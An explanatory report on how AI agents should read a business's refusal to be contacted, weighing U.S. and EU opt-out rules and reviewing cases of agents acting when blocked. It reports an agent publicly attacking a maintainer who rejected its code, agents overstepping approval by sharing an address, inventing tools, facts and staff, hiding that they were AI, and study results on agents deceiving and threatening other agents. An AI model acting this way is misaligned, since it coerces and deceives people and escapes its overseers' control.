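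The FCC has not decided whether to require an option like this. One industry group argued that it would burden companies, and the FCC asked for comments, with replies due by 28 December 2026. The FCC is also asking whether companies should act on an opt-out within seven business days instead of ten, whether people should always be able to opt out by replying to a text, and how an opt-out should apply to a company's affiliates. It also has not decided whether an opt-out should cover one telephone number or every number on a customer's account. The Edison Electric Institute, an association of electricity companies, wants it to cover only one.

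### Opt-outs from debt collectors, email and marketing

Regulation F lets a person contacted by a debt collector choose how much contact to refuse. She can opt out of emails or texts to a particular address or number. She can also ask the collector not to use a whole medium, such as the telephone, in which case it may still write to her. If she asks in writing for all contact about the debt to end, the collector may contact her again only for a few reasons, such as to say that it is ending its collection efforts or that it may use a particular legal remedy. Her request doesn't cancel the debt or prevent the collector from suing.

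An opt-out under CAN-SPAM covers one sender's commercial email to the address that received it, and has no effect on calls or texts. The sender may let recipients choose which types of email to refuse, but must also let them stop all of its commercial email. Congress settled this question for email in 2003, but the FCC has left it open for robocalls.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone may object to a company's use of their personal data for direct marketing. The company must then stop using the data for that purpose in every channel, whether it had been writing, texting or calling. It may still send them an invoice, because an invoice has a different purpose. Only individuals have this right, so the hotel's owner has it but an incorporated hotel does not. The owner's objection also wouldn't stop a guest from asking for a refund.

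### Five readings of the hotel's email

A request to stop can be read as applying to an address, a medium, a topic, a sender or a purpose. The table below shows what each reading, taken alone, would mean for a hotel that has emailed "do not contact us again".

| What the refusal attaches to | Closest legal rule | What the agent must stop doing | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address | CAN-SPAM opt-out | Emailing the address it has been using | Email the manager or ring the front desk |
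| A medium | Regulation F request not to use a medium | Emailing anyone at the hotel | Ring the front desk or text the owner |
| A topic | 2026 order on informational messages | Raising the deposit, in any channel | Ask the hotel about a new booking |
| A sender | 2024 revoke-all rule | Contacting the hotel for the traveller about anything | Contact the hotel for another guest |
| A purpose | GDPR objection to direct marketing | Trying to recover her $180, however it words the request | Warn the hotel that its website exposes guests' card details |

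Topic and purpose usually coincide, but not always. If the agent asks for a discount on a future stay to make up for the lost deposit, it has changed the topic but kept the purpose. If a refusal covered only the topic, an agent could easily get around it this way.

If the agent read the email as refusing only one address or medium, the telephone would be the obvious next step, and the hotel's attempt to end contact would lead to escalation. Such a narrow reading makes sense only if the hotel's words support it. "Stop emailing us" does name a medium, and the hotel may mean that it would rather talk. The agent could then borrow from the FCC's 2024 rule on clarifying texts. It would reply once to confirm that it will send no more emails, mention that the hotel can ask for a call, and treat silence as a no.

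"Do not contact us again" does not specify an address, medium or topic. "Contact" covers calls as well as emails, and the hotel is addressing the traveller through her agent. The most literal reading is therefore that the hotel wants to hear nothing more from her through any channel.

The scope of "us" is less clear. The word covers both the front desk and the owner's mobile, but if the hotel is part of a chain, a local manager probably can't speak for the head office. The traveller can still contact the chain's complaints department, unless it too asks her to stop.

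### Who pays for a wrong guess

The fraud alert is the best argument for reading refusals narrowly, because a person can lose something she values when others take her words too broadly. Someone acting for the traveller could also argue that a business that owes a guest money shouldn't be able to end the matter with a one-line email. But under Regulation F, even a consumer who certainly owes money can tell a professional collector to stop contacting her, and the collector then has to rely on remedies that don't need her cooperation. The traveller has a similar remedy in a card dispute.

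The argument for a broad reading is strongest when the next message would mainly benefit the sender. A bank that is unsure what a customer meant by "stop" is guessing on her behalf, because a mistake would mostly affect her. She would either get a reminder she didn't want or miss an alert she needed. The traveller's agent, by contrast, burdens the hotel if it resolves the doubt in its user's favour. If it reads the hotel's email too narrowly, the hotel's staff have to deal with the agent again, and if it reads the email too broadly, the traveller loses one more chance to persuade them.

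The FCC's distinction between informational and marketing messages roughly follows this difference, since alerts mostly help the people who receive them and advertisements mostly help the company. But the FCC sorts messages by whether they sell something, so it would count the traveller's call, which only asks for a refund, as informational. The call is still more like an advertisement because it mostly benefits the traveller who is making the request, so the hotel's refusal should get the broader reading.

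American law gives the hotel less protection than that. The hotel's email probably withdraws any consent the owner had given to artificial-voice calls on his mobile, because a caller that has not named an exclusive way to opt out must accept any reasonable one. But the agent is mostly free under the law to keep emailing the hotel and calling the front desk, unless its persistence amounts to harassment.

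To respect the hotel's decision, the agent must stop in every channel, with three exceptions. It may warn the hotel about exposed card details, because the warning benefits the hotel and its staff would presumably want it. Some courts expect a claimant to give notice before she sues, and Regulation F's exception for legal remedies suggests that one such notice is fair even after a complete refusal. The traveller should decide whether to send it, because an agent could too easily present another request for money as a legal notice. If the hotel later accepts a new booking from her, the agent may contact it about that booking, but not about the old deposit.

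### A second agent for the same traveller

Suppose Muse sent the two emails and received the hotel's answer, and the traveller now asks Gemini to phone the front desk. Gemini has no record of the refusal. But the hotel was addressing the traveller through Muse, so its request to stop applies to any agent acting for her. Otherwise, she could get around any refusal by switching to another agent.

Under the FCC's rules, a company that hires an outside firm to keep its do-not-call list is still liable if a household asks for no more sales calls and the request gets lost. The rule protects residential subscribers and not hotels, but the same reasoning applies here. CAN-SPAM sensibly provides that someone who sends commercial email for another company breaks the law's opt-out rule only if they knew, or should have known, that the recipient had opted out. By these standards, the traveller is at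 fault for the call, and Gemini is at fault only if it had reason to suspect a refusal.

However, an agent shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by never asking about earlier refusals. Before it contacts a business about a dispute, it could ask its user whether the business has told her to stop. Muse could put the refusal at the top of its report to the traveller, in words she can pass on. Neither measure would catch a user who lies. A list of refusals shared among Meta, Google and other developers would, but those developers would also learn which customers had disputes with which businesses. The FCC already restricts this kind of sharing by requiring companies covered by its rules to get a person's permission before forwarding her do-not-call request to most outsiders.

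The hotel's email does not apply to Muse when it works for a different guest, because the hotel has not refused that guest anything and she may have a good claim of her own. If the hotel had instead written "no more messages from AI agents", the refusal would cover all AI agents, including Muse and Gemini, whoever their users were. The traveller could still phone the hotel herself.

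## What agents have done when blocked, and how they behave when they speak

Few public cases show an AI agent escalating on its own after being blocked. In the best-documented case, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. There seems to be no comparable account of an agent phoning someone because its emails had failed. The evidence on how agents behave when they speak is also thin, and much of it comes from one shop in San Francisco, where an agent made false statements by phone and corrected them in writing.

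### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which changes go into the code. In February 2026, an AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, the website where the project's contributors work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own machines.

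The agent was answering a request that Matplotlib had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) says that Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself, spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code, and left it for beginners to practise on. Matplotlib also requires a human to take part in new contributions, which protects its volunteers from a flood of machine-written code. Shambaugh closed the agent's proposal.

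The agent then researched Shambaugh, wrote about 1,100 words on its own blog accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and posted a link in the discussion of its rejected code. That discussion was already public, but its readers mostly cared about the code, while anyone who searched for Shambaugh's name could find the blog post. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change.

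The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth accepting from anyone. But about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and had not read his account or the full discussion. His count was informal, but it suggests that a public post can hurt someone even when it fails to change the decision.

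Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his own account. He had recognised the author as an AI agent, so he never feared that an obsessive stranger was after him. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he was more bothered that other people might believe the attack. He had called the post defamatory in February, but by March he no longer thought it libellous, because the false parts were not the damaging ones. The agent published an apology but left the attack online.

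#### Did a human order it?

Some days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh quoted, and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but the statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", which contradicts the denial on the most important point. The operator probably left out a "not".

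OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The file also had an instruction not to be an asshole, under the heading "The Only Real Rule". That rule plainly covered the attack but did not prevent it. OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, and the operator could not say when the line about standing down had appeared.

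Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions to do so | 75% | It worked for 59 hours without a break, wrote faster than a person could, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time, and waited six days to come forward |
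| A person wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | No agent had done this before, and people often pose as bots on a social network for AI agents |

The agent's 59-hour stretch of activity is strong evidence against a person posing as an AI, because nobody types for two and a half days without sleep. It is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the attack, since one short message would have been enough to start it. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack eight hours into the stretch, and he accepts that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

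The operator bears some responsibility even if nobody ordered the attack. An agent that meets a rule against AI contributions can tell its user and wait. This agent did report comments on its work, but the operator had told it to handle them alone, which removed the step at which a person might have stopped it. When the agent later reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

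### Cases that only resemble escalation

Agents can make unwanted contact even when nothing has blocked them. In December 2025 the organisers of the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents work on shared goals, asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. One agent sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, thanking him for his work. Pike responded with a furious public post. Willison thought the attack on Shambaugh was significantly worse, because the Village's agents were wasting people's time but not trying to coerce anyone.

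The message to Pike was friendly, used an ordinary channel and asked him for nothing, but it still made him angry. A rule that restricted agents only after a refusal would not have prevented the message.

Another agent apparently overstepped its authority when nothing was blocking it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*, reports a complaint by Matt Robb, a Facebook Marketplace seller, that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup, all without his approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse is designed to ask before sensitive actions and to carry on with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. If Robb's account is right, either that safeguard failed or a permission he had given earlier covered more than he realised.

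The case most like the traveller's deposit comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses and studies what goes wrong. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven office vending machines whose agents took orders and complaints through a workplace chat program. At one point customers were asking for refunds, which Andon's staff handled by hand, but the staff had not answered for more than half an hour. In its private reasoning, the agent acting as chief executive began to describe the delay as an apocalypse that had "annihilated" its customer operations. It also created a long series of notes and tasks with almost no practical meaning.

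Andon reports no attempt by the agent to reach the staff some other way. The company had also seen other agents use words such as "empire" and "nuclear" without taking any power-seeking action. This is somewhat reassuring, but Andon also found that in extreme cases the sense of urgency made agents use their tools badly, and it warned that this could be dangerous in agents with more freedom. If an agent had a phone line and judged half an hour of silence to be a catastrophe, it might well decide it was justified in calling someone at home.

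A later Andon agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. In its blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that when a checkout tool broke, it immediately reported the fault to its overseers, whom it calls the Board. This is what an agent ought to do. Luna also mentions suppliers who "ghost" it but doesn't say how it responds, and it has not always described its own conduct accurately.

| Agent | Goal | Block | What it did next | Who authorised it | Reaction |
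|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Fix bugs in scientific software | Refusal, under a rule about AI contributions | Attacked the maintainer in a public post | Disputed; the operator denies ordering it | Public rebuttal |
| Andon's vending agent | Settle customers' refunds | Staff silent for over 30 minutes | Wrote alarmed notes to itself | Nobody | None reported |
| Luna | Run a shop | Broken checkout tool | Told its overseers | Part of its role | None reported |
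| AI Village agent | Perform acts of kindness | None | Emailed a stranger | Organisers set the goal | Anger |
| Muse | Sell an item | None | Agreed a price and gave out an address | Nobody, according to the seller | Public complaint |

Only MJ Rathbun moved to a channel that put more pressure on the person who had blocked it. Many telephone calls by AI systems are not escalations because the call is the first contact. For example, when a customer asks Google to check whether something is in stock, Google may call the shop and then send the customer the answer by email or text.

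### What a few cases can show

If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, his case shows that an agent can respond to a refusal with public pressure that nobody ordered. It does not show how often agents do so, and nobody has published how many agents had code rejected that month. One attack would be a rate of 1 in 200 if there were 200 such agents, but 1 in 200,000 if there were 200,000.

The count of attacks is also incomplete. Shambaugh's case became known because the agent acted in public, said on its website that it was an AI, and chose a target who had a blog and could investigate it. A clerk who gets four pushy calls from a guest's agent has little evidence of them afterwards, and may not know that the caller was an AI. An agent that escalates by publishing a blog post is therefore much more likely to be documented than one that escalates by phone.

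Publicity can make a single event look like several. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists six reports of the attack, four of them by Shambaugh. A fifth is a retraction by the news site Ars Technica, which had published quotations attributed to him that an AI had invented.

Developers could use their own logs to measure how often agents escalate after a refusal. If a company checked 3,000 randomly chosen tasks in which a counterparty had refused, and found no escalation in any of them, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that met a million refusals a year could still escalate nearly 1,000 times. Axios reports that some services are already preparing for large numbers of agents that keep trying to get tickets and other goods for their users.

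### Do agents turn to threats when persuasion fails?

Laboratory tests can provide the repeated trials that case reports lack. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to influence other agents by persuasion, deception or coercion. In three of the five settings, one agent asked a reviewing agent to approve something faulty, such as code with a security hole. The requesting agent could send up to four messages and could keep trying after a rejection.

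The researchers chose the tactic, so the experiment shows whether agents kept to the tactic they were given, not whether they would turn to threats on their own. In the persuasion trials, 57% of conversations contained a false claim, even though the instructions forbade the agents to make things up. The figure was 3.5% when agents had no instruction to influence the reviewer. Part of that gap may exist because the comparison conversations ended at the reviewer's first decision, which left less time to say anything false.

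This matters for a blocked agent because its user will normally ask it to persuade, not to lie. The traveller might tell her agent to make a good case for the refund without imagining that it would invent a promise from the manager.

Some models made threats far more often than others. When told to coerce the reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every conversation. In most of those conversations, they also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named human. Two Claude models made threats in only 21 of 4,461 trials across all the settings where the researchers tested coercion. Switching an agent to another model could therefore change how it treats a hotel clerk, even if the user's instructions stay the same.

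Threats achieved little with the reviewers. An instruction to coerce raised approvals by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its coercion trials and won approval in 18% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 won approval equally often and almost never threatened. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they usually named the coercion and wrote that it had no bearing on the decision. A clerk worried about her hotel's reputation might find a threat harder to dismiss.

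The scheduling test is closer to an ordinary errand. Two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and one was told to use a particular tactic to get its preferred slot. An agent told to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in only 2.7% of trials.

| Tactic | Got the preferred slot | Ended with no meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

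The coercion trials allowed fewer messages, so their share of failed negotiations may be somewhat too high. Agents that pressed hard often turned down a compromise and ended up with nothing. The traveller's equivalent would be refusing a voucher for half the deposit and then hearing nothing more from the hotel.

On these results, a developer who rewarded an agent only for its successes would encourage lying more than threatening, because both users lost when the talks collapsed and deception caused the fewest collapses.

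Smith and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which leading models resorted to blackmail. Those experiments come closer to spontaneous escalation, but their scenarios were artificial, and the models may also have guessed that they were being tested. Smith and colleagues did not rule this out for their own agents. Those agents all communicated in writing, and none of their messages went to a human.

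### How a rule can get lost on the way to the telephone

People will soon hang up on a phone agent that pauses for ten seconds before each answer, whereas an agent that writes emails can take that long or longer over every sentence. Developers of phone agents therefore tend to choose fast models, which are often smaller and reason less before answering. Such a model may follow a simple instruction well but handle an unexpected question badly.

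The model that speaks may also have less information than the model that writes. Bland's *Meta Muse* explains that Muse can use Bland's separate service to place a call and then read the results. Andon also divides work among agents inside its businesses, with a lead agent acting as chief executive while others handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers (Fortune, 2026).

Information can get lost whenever one model hands a task to another. Suppose the traveller's agent has promised the hotel by email that it will not ask the desk staff for a decision, then gives a voice model a short brief: "Call the hotel and resolve the $180 deposit." The voice model, which never saw the promise, breaks it by asking the clerk to decide on the spot. The clerk has no reason to care that two models were involved.

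The remedy is to pass on the history with the task. The brief should include any refusals and promises, what the agent may ask for, and when it must hang up. If the brief is long, though, a fast model may miss a line in the middle.

Speech is also harder to check before it reaches anyone. A customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend once persuaded one of Andon's vending agents to look for advanced language-processing algorithms for him. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. If the agent had phoned instead, a reviewer could have listened in or read a transcript afterwards, but could not have stopped a sentence before the university heard it.

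### The tea that Luna never ordered

Andon used different models for Luna's writing and its voice, so the shop is a small natural experiment in how an agent behaves when it speaks. NBC News telephoned Luna several days before the shop's official opening in spring 2026. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, quoting NBC, reports that Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the brand, although the shop did not sell tea.

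Several minutes after the call, Luna emailed NBC. "We do not sell tea," it wrote. "I don't know why I said that." Luna added that it had a problem with inventing plausible details "under conversational pressure". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, said that the text system was much more reliable than the voice system, and the company's staff switched to dealing with Luna only in writing.

The email shows that Luna's writing model could recognise the mistake and was willing to correct it. Its explanation of the mistake deserves less weight, because a different model had spoken. "I don't know why I said that" was therefore more accurate than it may have sounded, and the remark about conversational pressure was at best a guess about another system.

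A correction also has to reach people before they act. NBC had time to check the claim before publishing. But a hotel clerk who hears from an agent that "the manager approved this yesterday" might issue the refund during the call. If the correction came by email five minutes later, she would still have to explain the payment.

Luna may have repeated the mistake in a later telephone interview with Sherwood News, when it spoke of "our tea or chocolate" and gave typical profit margins for both, though the shop might have begun to stock tea by then. Luna also said that it bought a tungsten cube for $162, sold it for $225 and made a margin of about 28%, which is correct. A caller that gets its sums right will sound reliable on other subjects too, and a listener can't easily tell which details it has made up.

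Agents also invent things in writing. In Andon's 2025 report, a vending agent built on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When a staff member doubted this, the agent gave the tool a technical name and listed its inputs. It never admitted making the tool up, even after he mentioned a possible shutdown. Another agent invented a four-person pricing team. When asked for their names, it noted in its private reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, then gave four. Andon says practically all the deception it found consisted of agents making things up to please a customer.

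The tea fits that pattern, so the telephone did not create a new kind of dishonesty, though it may have made an existing kind more frequent. It is unclear from this case whether it did, because the model, the information available to it and the channel all changed together. If Andon had given the voice model's job to the text model, the tea might or might not have come up.

### Job applicants who did not know

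Luna also hired the shop's staff. It advertised on Indeed and other job sites, invited 20 candidates to a phone interview and offered jobs to a few, according to Good Morning America. Petersson said that Luna sometimes made an offer after about three minutes and at other times set a very high bar. Such inconsistency is also a risk for users, because a voice agent too eager to make a deal could accept $60 for a $180 deposit before the traveller hears about the offer.

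Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked directly. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's reasoning that disclosure in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That reasoning shows why disclosure matters. If some people would decline to deal with an AI employer, not telling them takes that choice away.

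A better voice model would not have helped, because Luna had decided that disclosing it was an AI was bad for recruitment. It made that argument about the written job listing, where it had as much time as it liked to write a disclosure. It wrongly omitted the disclosure from both the listing and the interviews that followed.

The applicants had a lot at stake. Fortune notes that the people Luna chose became formal employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protection. Those it rejected may never have learned that software had assessed them. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, classes the shop as a case of actual harm, citing Luna's false statements and its surveillance of workers.

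### Comparing conduct in text and speech

Few studies directly compare how one agent treats other people in text and in speech. Researchers have mostly asked whether a user can get a harmful answer out of a model by speaking instead of typing. OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card of 2024 reported that the model refused forbidden requests about as reliably in speech as in text. But the same model handled both, and the requests came from users, so the result does not show whether a fast voice model will abide by a refusal that a hotel sent to a slower text model two days earlier.

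A more relevant finding is that voice systems often ignore a speaker's tone. A clerk who sighs and says "I suppose I could check" has agreed only in words. An agent that uses its written rule about refusals on a call could follow the rule and still miss her reluctance.

Agents can behave differently with different audiences even when all the communication is written. Andon found that its agents' messages to each other were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers. A developer who tested only the polite messages would have missed the "nuclear" ones. Similarly, a developer who tests an agent's emails learns little about how it behaves on calls.

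A useful test would give an agent the same blocked task many times, half in writing and half by telephone. The other party would refuse at a set point, and the researchers would count how often the agent disclosed that it was an AI, invented a fact, repeated the request or contacted someone else. Some telephone trials should use the same model as the written ones, and some the faster model the product uses. If only the faster model broke the rules, a developer could fix the problem by changing the model or its brief. If both did, speech itself would be the cause, and the agent should probably use calls only for simple questions.
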